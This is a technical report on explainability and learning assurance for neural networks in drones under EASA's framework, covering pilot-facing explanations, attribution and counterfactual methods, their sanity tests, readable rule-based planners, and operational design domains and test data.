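The clearest changes since 2024 are the move to proposed specifications in NPA 2025-07 and the addition of level 3 in EASA's Proposed Issue 03. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the main elements of the 2025 framework. Waller's slides on the 2025 proposal appear to show over-reliance on AI moving from the ethics assessment to human factors, and interaction with AI moving from the ethics assessment to explainability. This would be sensible because a manufacturer can measure over-reliance in trials with pilots.

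EASA's description of explainability now also covers more than how an application produces its results. Its September 2026 conference paper describes information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". On that description, telling the pilot that nobody tested the network on snow is part of the explanation. The EXP numbers here come from Issue 02, and applicants should check them against the text EASA applies to their project.

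### When the pilot of a supervised drone needs reasons

EASA's attributes describe a good explanation but don't show when in a flight one is needed. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) list questions that help to identify those moments. They were developing DroneResponse, a system in which people supervise several drones on missions such as searching for a drowning person. Four of their questions for firefighters and other users concern explanations. In what concrete situations would people need a drone's behaviour explained? Why would they need an explanation there? What should it include, such as the current task, the goal or the reasons? When might a person override the decision after seeing the explanation, and how?

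One of their scenarios shows why the answers matter. A drone with a low battery normally flies back to its launch point. But in a man-overboard search, if no other drone or rescuer is nearby, a drone that has found the victim would stay until its battery ran out and then land in the water as a beacon. A supervisor who doesn't know this may think the drone is failing to return and recall it.

The question about overriding is probably the most useful for writing requirements. An explanation can wait until after the flight if nothing in it could change what the pilot does. For the pad network, the pilot needs to see the pad, because seeing an obstacle might lead the pilot to stop the descent. Nothing the pilot could learn in 15 seconds about the network's internal features would change that decision. Agrawal and colleagues tested their questions on a firefighting scenario by answering them afterwards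 from earlier brainstorming sessions. They had not yet used the questions in live interviews.

They also considered it critical to give reasons for all of a drone's decisions. A later experiment on the same system, reported in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), casts doubt on that. In the experiment, 78 crowd workers each watched one of five videos of recorded missions, each about 90 seconds long, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The drones reported events such as mist or a person on the ground, and some of the reports were false.

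When two drones reported events at once, 64% of the crowd workers who saw brief labels beside the drones understood both events, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanation boxes. The direction is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the 78 participants were spread over five videos. That is about 16 people per video on average, so a gap of 16 percentage points is roughly three people. The effect of simultaneous events on attention looks stronger. With a single event, more than 80% of the workers checked the drone's video or wanted to, but with two events only about 20% reported viewing both drones' videos.

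False reports were hard to catch. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began tracking it, and five of the seven experienced participants accepted that a person was there. Crowd workers who saw this video got 23% of the mission's details right, compared with 62.5% for a video in which a drone correctly reported mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias (uncritical acceptance of a machine's output). Their design can't establish that, because no group watched a video without explanations. The picture itself may also have caused errors, since 10 of the 15 complaints about recognising objects came from people who watched the false-person video.

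They advise showing no more than four pieces of information, giving priority to uncertain and consequential decisions, and supplying evidence that the user can check. Their interface left out the detailed explanation when the drone's confidence was high. Doing the same for the pad network would be a mistake, because its false scores in the accident were all high.

### Better decisions or only more confidence?

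*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* reports an experiment from August 2026 that did include a group without explanations. The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI concepts, audited alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The researchers divided them into three equal groups, one of which saw only the system's verdict, while another had a dashboard of explanations and the third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, of which the system had got 14 right and six wrong. The researchers chose the alerts so that the system's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Participants gave an answer before and after using their interface.

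| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Gave a correct final answer | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but the system was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so a person who always agreed with it would have scored 70%, and the chatbot group did barely better than that.

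Suppose each final answer simply accepted or rejected the verdict. Let *a* be the share of right verdicts accepted and *b* the share of wrong verdicts accepted. Agreement is then 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*, and accuracy is 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*). Solving these equations with each group's averages gives an *a* of about 76% with the verdict only and 93% with either interface, and a *b* of about 70% with the verdict only, 70% with the dashboard and 80% with the chatbot. By this estimate, explanations made people more likely to accept the system's verdict when it was right. People caught no more of its errors with the dashboard than with the verdict alone, and fewer with the chatbot.

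Participants' ratings would not have revealed this. Average trust was 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot, and the chatbot also scored slightly higher for understanding and usefulness. A manufacturer that used trust as its pass criterion would therefore have judged the two about equal or preferred the chatbot. EASA lists trust among the purposes of operational explanations, but notes that a warning of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust. Such a warning should not increase trust, because explanations should lower trust when that is warranted.

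A defender of explanations can reply that accepting more correct verdicts is a benefit, since an operator who dismisses a genuine jamming alert may lose the drone. The comparison between the two interfaces is also uncertain, because each group had only 19 people, individual results varied widely, and the researchers report significance tests across all three groups but none for the chatbot against the dashboard. Participants didn't have to be drone operators, and in service a system's confidence may be a better guide than it was in this experiment.

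A different reply is that the interfaces presented the explanations badly. The researchers suggest "cognitive forcing", which makes users check a specific piece of evidence before they can confirm a verdict. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang similarly expect that helping users to evaluate a decision will work better than showing them a confidence score. Neither team tested its proposal. Until somebody does, a manufacturer should claim that explanations help a pilot to catch a network's errors only if it has measured this on its own system. The same caution applies to investigators, perhaps more directly, because the participants were also auditing alerts after the event. An investigator who questions a chatbot about a crash could be persuaded by its fluent answers to drop a correct suspicion.

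### Requirements for the invented drone

The table applies all this to the pad network. The numbers are illustrative, and a real applicant would need to agree them with the authority.

| Person | Question | Time available | Form of answer | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | Should I stop this descent? | 8 seconds | Live picture of the pad, the words "Pad scored clear: descending" and a stop button | In trials, pilots stop all 60 descents onto obstructed pads that the network scored as clear, and at most 30 of 600 onto clear pads |
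| Design engineer | Which conditions produce false high scores? | Days or weeks | Account of the whole model, with explanations of individual errors | The engineer correctly predicts whether the score will reach 0.95 for at least 80 of 100 new pictures, half of which do |
| Certifying authority | Does the network respond to obstacles throughout its operational design domain? | Weeks or months, before approval | Written argument about the whole model, linked to test results and known limits | An outside reviewer repeats a sample of the explanations with the same results, and every condition in the domain has either evidence or an operating restriction |
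| Investigator | Why did this frame score 0.97, and what would have brought it below 0.95? | Weeks or months, after the accident | Explanation of each of the five scores, from the version that flew | Two analysts working separately identify the same change to the picture, and it brings the score below 0.95 when they rerun the network |

The pilot's 8 seconds are calculated from the descent. The drone descends from 30 metres at 2 metres per second. If it must stop at least 10 metres above the pad, it reaches that limit after 10 seconds, and the pilot loses one second waiting for the picture to arrive and one for the stop command to take effect. A pilot who is looking at another drone when the descent begins has less time, so the trials should use as many drones per pilot as the operator intends to use in service.

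The test uses 60 obstructed pads because pilots who missed one in 20 would have only about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of stopping all 60 descents. A perfect result is therefore reasonable evidence that pilots miss fewer than one in 20, provided that the trials are independent. They would not be independent if one pilot made all 60 attempts and had learned what to expect. The 600 clear pads prevent a pilot from passing by stopping every descent. They also make obstacles less expected, although obstacles are still far more common in the test than they should be in service.

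The answer given to the pilot contains the action, the reason for it and a means of checking that reason, which is what the pilot needs to make the decision. It gives almost no information about how the network works, and some assessors may object that it is hardly an explanation under EASA's 2024 definition.

The manufacturer can also test the investigator's row before any accident. It could set up a test pad with an obstacle that the network is known to miss, let the drone begin its descent under safe conditions, and give the recorded data to two analysts who don't know what was on the pad.

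## Choosing an explanation method and testing it

Once the pass criteria are agreed, the manufacturer has to find methods that can meet them. It can divide a score among the inputs, compare the case with other cases, fit a simpler model that imitates the network, or replace part of the network with something people can read. Most of these methods can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with what the network computed, so the manufacturer has to test the method it chooses on its own network.

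### Dividing up the score

Occlusion is the easiest attribution method to understand. An engineer covers a small square of the picture with a neutral colour, reruns the network, notes how far the score falls and moves on to the next square. The results form a saliency map, in which the brightest areas mattered most to the output. Each frame from the invented drone divides into 300 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so its map takes 300 runs of the network.

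Gradients take less computation. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly, and a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all 921,600 input values. Gradients can be misleading, though, because once a score has levelled off near 1, the gradient may be close to zero even for the features that raised it.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got round this by adding up gradients along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline *x*′, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes as standing for the "absence" of input, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*. The credit for input *i* is

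IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where *f* is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The credits always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. In practice the software replaces the integral with an average over some tens of points along the line.

The function f = x₁·x₂ shows how much an explanation depends on the baseline. At the point (2, 3), the output is 6. The gradient is x₂ for x₁ and x₁ for x₂.

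| Baseline | Points along the line | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2α, 3α) | 2 × ∫3α dα = 3 | 3 × ∫2α dα = 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | (1 + α, 3α) | 1 × ∫3α dα = 1.5 | 3 × ∫(1 + α) dα = 4.5 | 6 |

The function, the input and the total are the same, but x₂ gets half the credit with one baseline and three quarters with the other. Neither result is a mistake, because the credit depends on the baseline the analyst chooses.

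For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black picture as a possible baseline. That would be a poor choice for the invented accident if the obstacle were a black bag. The term (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so the bag would get no credit however much it affected the network's output. A photograph of the same pad when empty would be better. If the empty pad scored 0.99 and the obstructed one 0.97, the credits would add up to −0.02, and the investigator would learn that the network hardly responded to the obstacle.

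Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the output in another way. They average the change that each input makes when it joins the others, over every order in which the inputs could join:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. Here *n* is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their real values and the rest have baseline values. For x₁·x₂, the Shapley values match the integrated gradients from both baselines. For x₁·x₂² at (2, 3), where the output is 18, they differ: from a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 9 and 9, but integrated gradients gives 6 and 12. The attributions therefore depend on the choice of method as well as the choice of baseline.

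Calculating exact Shapley values for n inputs requires 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 regions of a picture. The usual software, SHAP, approximates them. According to Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) in *Explainable AI*, Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, needs a lot of computation, whereas a gradient-based version can handle hundreds of millions of points. SHAP also works for networks that steer. The input is then the state of the aircraft or machine, and the output is the action (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

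*Physics-Informed Telemetry Simulation and SHAP-Based Explainable Machine Learning* (Karkadakattil, 2026) applies SHAP to simulated drone telemetry with four kinds of injected fault: gyroscope drift, battery sag, motor degradation and GPS glitches. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, classified short stretches of flight as normal or faulty. It correctly classified all 272 normal stretches and 25 of the 27 faulty ones. SHAP ranked gyroscope statistics highest and battery statistics next, which fits the injected faults, but that ranking is an average over all the test data. An investigator would need to know whether SHAP picks out the battery in a stretch where only the battery failed, and whether it still does so with data from real flights.

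Whatever the method, an input's credit does not predict what the output would have been without that input. In the example with baseline (1, 0), x₁ has a credit of 1.5 and x₂ has a credit of 4.5, but resetting x₁ alone to its baseline value would cut the output by 3, and resetting x₂ alone would cut it by 6.

### Examples and counterfactuals

An engineer can also search the training set for pictures that the network treats like the accident frame. Software records the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, and finds training pictures with similar ones. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) suggests such a search for an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures included the R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a part shaped rather like a cone. Comparing the two gives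 an engineer a good hypothesis, but the network may not have used the resemblance that is obvious to a person.

A counterfactual is an altered input that would have produced a different output. For the accident frame *x*, the analyst looks for the closest *x*′ with f(x′) below 0.95. If "closest" means the smallest total change in pixel values, the search may find faint noise that lowers the score but that no camera would record. The analyst should therefore restrict the search to changes that could really happen, such as a brighter obstacle, a lower sun or less motion blur. Counterfactuals are unusually easy to verify, because anyone who has the frame and the weights can rerun the network.

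Counterfactuals also suit the invented accident because the network failed to respond to an obstacle. Cima and colleagues argue that a missed object may be harder to explain than a detection. An enlarged picture of an aircraft proves that a detection was right, but nothing comparable shows that the network was right to detect nothing. A counterfactual at least shows what the obstacle would have had to look like for the network to respond.

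The right counterfactual depends on whether the analyst wants to reproduce the failure or prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) formalizes this distinction. Suppose glare and a shadow were both present, and either alone would have given the obstructed pad a high score. Glare is sufficient, so an engineer can use it to reproduce the failure. To prevent the failure, the manufacturer has to deal with both, because removing only the glare would leave the shadow. The paper's approach avoided failures more often than an earlier method that did not use causal reasoning, and it took less computing time.

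### Fitting a simpler model

A small model that imitates the network can serve as an explanation if people can follow it. The imitation may hold only near one input. LIME, a widely used method that Cima and colleagues describe, looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the network *f*, π gives more weight to inputs close to the one in question, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. For a picture, the software greys out random combinations of patches, runs the network on each version and fits a weighted sum that uses only a few patches. The weights then form a saliency map. The analyst has to decide how large the patches are and how near is "near", and both choices can change the map.

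Engineers often fit a decision tree to the behaviour of a network that steers. The tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in an action. Fitting it once to a recording of the network in flight is not enough, because the tree's small errors lead it into situations that the recording does not contain. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses DAgger, which fits the tree repeatedly. In each round, the tree takes control in simulation, the network supplies the action it would have chosen in each situation the tree reaches, and the software adds these situations and actions to the data and refits the tree.

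The imitator can still choose differently from the network. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 end points chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test situations, and the network's choice was almost always among the tree's top three. A larger imitator is not necessarily more faithful. A forest of 100 trees, with more than 190,000 nodes in total, agreed with the network only 63.3% of the time.

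If the network flies the drone and the tree only explains it, 78.3% agreement means the tree misdescribes more than one decision in five. Crashes tend to happen in unusual situations, where the tree had few examples to learn from, so an investigator should check that the tree reproduces the network's action in that situation before using its branches to explain it. If the tree itself flies the drone, its branches describe the decision exactly, and the disagreement with the network matters only if it makes the drone fly worse.

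### Models that people can read

*Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone planner that makes decisions with s(CASP), a logic programming system, and no neural network. The planner reasons from written rules and a list of facts, such as where the drone is and what it is carrying. For each step, it looks for an action that one rule suggests for reaching the goal and that other rules allow. It works backwards from the question to the facts, and the chain of rules it used becomes a justification tree that a person can read. For example, one rule forbids spraying a garden bed when somebody is standing near it. Engineers can change such a rule without retraining anything.

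In a simulated city, the planner inspected objects, looked for debris and trespassing vehicles, sprayed garden beds and made deliveries. It took about 1.3 seconds on a laptop to reason through each decision. Kimbrell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow for threats such as falling debris.

They also describe the planner's decisions as guaranteed to be correct, which is true only if the facts it receives are correct. The simulator supplied perfect information about the surroundings, so the tests included no perception errors. When the planner has no evidence of a constraint, it assumes there is none. In the invented accident, it could therefore have produced a valid proof that the descent was allowed, because the obstacle was missing from its facts. When no rule suggests an action, the planner picks from all the allowed actions, and the tree then shows why the action was allowed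 but not why it was a good choice.

*NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies readable rules to the output of a small neural network. The network divides a drone's camera picture into regions and labels them as grass, paving, water, people and so on. Conventional code works out which regions are flat, large or close to one another. The software then uses the rules to reject landing sites near people, obstacles or walls, and records which rules and facts led to each rejection. A language model drafted the rules and experts corrected them before the tests, so no language model runs in flight.

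In one failure, the network labelled a paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as paving. The system then applied its rules correctly to those wrong labels. An investigator could not learn from the record why the network confused pipes with paving, but could see that the error came from perception and not from the rules. The invented drone produces only a single score for "clear", with no intermediate labels to inspect.

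### Randomising the weights

If an explanation reflects what the network learned, destroying what it learned should change the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels so that it could not learn any real relationship between images and labels.

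*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed the test because their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network, which gives clean outlines. A plain edge detector would find the same outlines, but they look like evidence because people recognise the object. Simple gradients passed, as did ordinary Grad-CAM, which maps the activity of a late layer back onto the picture.

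*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that whether a method passes the checks depends on the task. On pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the checks to networks that locate objects, which are closer to the networks a drone carries.

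The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 (1 would mean the same pattern) after the researchers randomised all the weights. Yet the tenth of the image ranked most important overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which tested a different method, two measures showed almost no change after the researchers randomised the last three layers, while a third, structural similarity, fell to about 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because earlier work had found that such scores can stay deceptively high. An engineer should therefore use several measures and compare the overlap of the top regions with chance.

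### Deleting what is said to matter

A deletion test removes parts of the input, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and measures how quickly the network's output falls. An insertion test adds the parts to a blank image in the same order and measures how quickly the output rises. Neither test requires knowing in advance what the network should have used.

That is an advantage over checking whether the map highlights the right object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a network may rely on an object's surroundings, in which case a faithful map will highlight the surroundings and look wrong. An engineer who rejects maps because they look odd may then discard those that reveal a fault and keep unfaithful ones that highlight the object.

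An engineer who deletes part of an image has to replace it with something, and the replacement can itself change the score. If the pad's painted edge becomes a black strip, the score may fall because the training images contained no black strips. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that results depend on the size of the deleted patches, on what replaces them and on which output the test measures. The engineer could repeat the test with black, blurred and realistic replacements, and distrust any ranking of methods that changes between them.

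Two investigators could explain the same decision differently even if their methods passed the test equally well. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan vehicle routes. Disturbing the single most highly credited location changed the next decision in about half of the steps. Gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were almost equally good at finding such locations, but they emphasised different kinds of information.

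The direction of an effect seems harder to get right than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a model with the effects of changing those features. Attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, but no reliable relationship with its direction. An investigator who wants to know whether a shadow raised or lowered the pad's score should edit the shadow and rerun the network rather than rely on the sign of an attribution.

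For errors in locating objects, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) measures how often a saliency map can guide the network to the correct detection after the network has failed. This measure is more practical, and it is close to what an accident investigator wants from a map.

### Planting a known cause

The most convincing test is to train a network whose decisions have a known cause. The manufacturer could train a copy of the pad network on pictures in which every clear pad has a small orange square in one corner and no obstructed pad does. The copy will probably learn to use the square, and the engineer can confirm this by adding the square to obstructed pads and checking whether the scores rise sharply. An attribution method fails if it does not highlight the square in this copy. This test is easy to pass, because a small, bright square is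 much simpler to find than low contrast across half the picture, so the engineer should also plant some diffuse causes, such as a slight haze.

None of the 2025 and 2026 tests of saliency maps above used an aircraft's network, so a drone manufacturer can't rely on them to rank methods, but they do give it a reason to test a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one measure of stability (how much the explanation changes when the input barely changes), along with the known weaknesses that apply to the case.

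### What EASA and Daedalean concluded

CoDANN II came out of a joint project in 2020 and 2021 between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. In it, Cima and colleagues used the example of a camera system that detects other aircraft. They concluded that explaining the whole network through pictures of its internal filters, or artificial images that excite particular parts of it, can expose bad training but can't show that the network is sound. They expected the main explanation of the whole system to come from learning assurance, especially statistical evidence about how often the network fails.

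They saw more use for explanations of single outputs, which could help engineers find systematic errors, help pilots judge a detection and help investigators after an accident. But they warned that applying techniques blindly could create false confidence, and wanted requirements set before anyone chose a technique. They proposed four requirements for saliency maps. The maps should change when the network is untrained, change when the labels are shuffled, not use the correct answer, and behave sensibly on known pictures, for example by being strongest around the objects.

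The last of these needs qualifying in light of *SVD-Fusion CAM*. If a detector relies on the sky around an aircraft, a faithful map must highlight the sky. An assessor should therefore consider whether such a map reveals a fault in the network before counting it against the method.

Later research has examined the internal workings of vision networks more closely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the corners of a runway in pictures taken on approach, then broke down its internal activations into 512 recurring patterns. The pictures came from two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery, so patterns that appeared about equally often in all four probably represented the runway and its surroundings, such as threshold markings and the horizon. Patterns concentrated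 in one or two sources probably represented style, such as colour or texture. The first group accounted for 82% of the final stage's reliance on these patterns.

This is the kind of evidence that CoDANN II lacked, and a certification reviewer can look at the pictures behind each pattern. It is still weak evidence that the network is good. A version trained from scratch scored 80% on the same measure, although its average error was 7.4 pixels against 4.4. The four sources might also share an irrelevant feature, such as clear skies, which the method would then count as part of the task. Valentin and colleagues leave the most important experiment, removing individual patterns to see whether the output changes, for future work.

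CoDANN II did not examine models that are readable by design. Cima and colleagues assumed that simpler models could not reach the performance these applications needed, and that assumption is now the main point of dispute.

### Explain the network or replace it?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use transparent models instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. In a transparent model, the explanation and the decision come from the same rules. Cima and colleagues quote Rudin's objection that saliency maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". The route-planning result supports the objection, since equally faithful methods gave different explanations.

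Rudin's side can also cite cases where readability did not reduce performance. NEUROSYMLAND chose a safe site in 61 of 72 simulated scenes, while four other systems did so in 37 to 57. The lead over the best of them was only four scenes, so it is safer to conclude that the rules did no harm. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a decision tree that imitated a network scored 233 on average in a simple simulated Moon landing, while the network scored 149.

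The best evidence on the other side comes from harder control problems. In the same study, a tree that imitated a network controlling a simulated running robot scored 5,023, 44% below the network's 8,898. A tree gives one fixed command at each end point, which suits a choice between a few actions better than the continuous adjustment of several joints or motors. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) reports that a readable controller cut a wind farm's imbalance costs by 82%, compared with 93% for the opaque one, so it left 18% of the costs rather than 7%. A wind farm's operator may accept that in return for a controller whose decisions can be justified. A drone that lost a similar share of its ability to hold position in gusts might be less safe, even if its decisions were easier to explain.

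Defenders of opaque models can add that nobody in this dispute has done perception without a neural network. Kimbrell and colleagues took perception data directly from the simulator, while Qian and colleagues used a neural network for perception and traced most of their failures to it. Writing rules that recognise a child's bicycle from the 921,600 numbers in an image does not look feasible.

For a delivery drone, this suggests using written rules for some tasks and networks for others. The decision to land is slow, involves few options and can follow written rules with little loss of performance, so a manufacturer would need a good reason to leave it to a network. Perception will stay opaque and need explaining afterwards, but why the network labelled a region as paving is a narrower question than why the drone landed. The choice is least settled for fast control. None of these studies measured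 whether readable models help investigators find the right cause more often, which is the benefit that would justify a loss of performance.

### Matching the method to the question

Limited computing power rules out some methods in flight. *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) used a tiny drone whose processor has 192 KB of working memory, and ran the learned planner on a separate computer that sent commands by radio. One uncompressed frame from the invented drone takes up 900 KB, too big to fit in that memory. At the upper end for small drones, NEUROSYMLAND ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact computer with a graphics processor, where it used 5.6 GB of memory and 12.3 watts. Each frame took 1,043 milliseconds to process, of which the rules took only 20.

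Occlusion would be too slow during a landing, even on a capable computer. If one run of the pad network takes 50 milliseconds, the 300 runs needed for a single map take 15 seconds, as long as the whole descent. Integrated gradients needs fewer passes, but the pilot could do little with the map during the landing. In most cases the drone only has to record its inputs and software version, and a computer on the ground can produce the explanation later.

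| Question | Time available | Computing power on board | Method | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I stop this descent? | Seconds | Enough to send video | Live picture of the pad, with no saliency map | Trials with pilots |
| Which rule and which facts led to this action? | About a second, or after the flight | A compact computer with a graphics processor, if a network supplies the facts | Readable rules over labelled perception | Insert false facts and see whether the record exposes them |
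| Which parts of the frame contributed to the score? | Hours, after the flight | Enough to save frames | Integrated gradients from several stated baselines, compared with occlusion | Randomise weights, delete regions, plant a cause |
| What would have kept the score below 0.95? | Days, after the flight | Enough to save frames | Counterfactuals limited to realistic changes | Rerun the version that flew |
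| Did the training data contain anything similar? | Hours, after the flight | Enough to save frames | Training pictures with similar activations | Edit the shared feature and see whether the score changes |
| How does the steering network behave in general? | Weeks, before approval | None | Decision tree that imitates the network | Measure agreement, especially in rare situations |
| Does the vision network rely on the right things? | Weeks, before approval | None | Analysis of internal patterns | Remove patterns and see whether the output changes |

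## Setting the learned component's limits and monitoring them in flight

A faithful explanation can show why the pad network gave one frame a score of 0.97, but not how often or in which conditions such scores are wrong. Manufacturers use learning assurance to establish both. They then add run-time monitors, programs that check during flight whether the component is still within its limits and switch to a simpler behaviour if it isn't. Some engineers conclude that a component with good enough limits needs no explanation. Whether they are right depends on how well learning assurance and the monitors work.

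EASA arranges learning assurance as a W, made of two joined Vs. Engineers usually draw conventional aviation development as a single V, with requirements leading down to design and code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. The first V in the W goes down from requirements through data to training, then up to verification of the trained model. The second goes down as engineers move the model to the aircraft's computer, then up through a second round of verification to the original requirements.

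### Declaring the conditions

EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which sets out the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain, which does so for the learned component. The component's domain needs more detail, including image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It is usually narrower than the system's domain, but it is occasionally wider because training a little beyond a limit can improve performance near that limit.

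EASA sets objectives for this step but no method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-step method. The developer describes how people will use the system, defines the system's domain, breaks the system into functions, derives the component's domain and uses that domain to choose the network's inputs. Applied to a collision-avoidance system, the method produced a more detailed domain than earlier ones for the same use, although it could still omit important conditions.

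The table shows part of a domain for the invented drone, with illustrative limits.

| Condition | Whole drone | Pad network | How the drone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun above the horizon | Any, including night | At least 10° | Clock and position |
| Height above the pad | Up to 120 m | 25 to 35 m | Rangefinder |
| Wind | Up to 12 m/s | Up to 8 m/s | Motion sensors and motor speeds |
| Pad surface | Any | Dry, without snow | Needs another vision model |
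| Obstacle | Any | At least 20 cm across, in clear contrast with the pad | Impossible until something has detected the obstacle |

The drone has no means of checking the limit in the last row, so it can't enforce it. A manufacturer that knows its network misses low-contrast obstacles can honestly exclude them from the domain, and the invented accident might then count as flight outside the limits. But the manufacturer should still treat that row as a known weakness that needs another safeguard.

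Limits can also depend on one another. For example, the sun may need to be higher for a glossy pad than for a matt one because of glare. EASA expects the definition of the domain to include such links.

### From conditions to data

The domain determines which pictures the manufacturer must collect. EASA wants requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, resolution and labels, for protection against corruption, and for how complete and representative each data set is.

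One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into boxes and count the pictures in each. Five conditions with four ranges each give 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes, so 50 pictures per box makes 51,200 pictures in total. Adding two more conditions, such as surface and type of obstacle, raises this to 16,384 boxes and 819,200 pictures. Some boxes are impossible and can stay empty. Simulated pictures can fill some of the others, though EASA would ideally like the test set to be real data supplemented by simulated data.

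A complete data set may not be representative of the conditions in service. It might have as many pictures taken at dusk as at noon, even though the aircraft may rarely fly at dusk. The manufacturer therefore needs results for each box as well as an average weighted by how often each box occurs in service. The data can also have a gap even when every box is full. If every obstacle in the pictures is brightly coloured and colour is not one of the listed conditions, counting the pictures in each box will not reveal that dull obstacles are missing.

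Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find runways in synthetic pictures from a data set made for that task. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training pictures were inside the domain the researchers had defined. The check covered only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the data set did not record weather or lighting.

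They discarded the rest and divided the remaining pictures by runway, using 22 runways for training and five for validation, because pictures of the same runway are too alike. A drone manufacturer should likewise divide its pictures by pad. If frames from one descent end up in both the training and test sets, the test will partly measure how well the network has memorized that pad.

### Training, verifying and moving the network

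Engineers fit the weights to the training set, compare versions of the network on the validation set and keep the test set for the end. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantees drawn from it, since the engineers may pick the version that happens to suit those pictures. If the final test leads engineers to change the data or the training, EASA expects they may need a new test set.

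EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than in development. One classical formula for this gap is

G < √{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}

where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With *d* at one million, a gap of one percentage point would take about 124 billion pictures. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to help with large networks. The alternative is a large test set. By a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality), about 15,000 independent test pictures are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no more than one point above the measured one. That holds only if the pictures in service come from the same mix as the test.

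The average error rate is not enough by itself. EASA expects engineers to show that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not change the output much anywhere in the domain. They should also test the network in adverse conditions such as fog, on pictures from outside the domain, and on "adversarial" pictures altered to mislead it. Finally, they should retrain it from another random start, because if it then behaves quite differently, the training process is not reliably repeatable.

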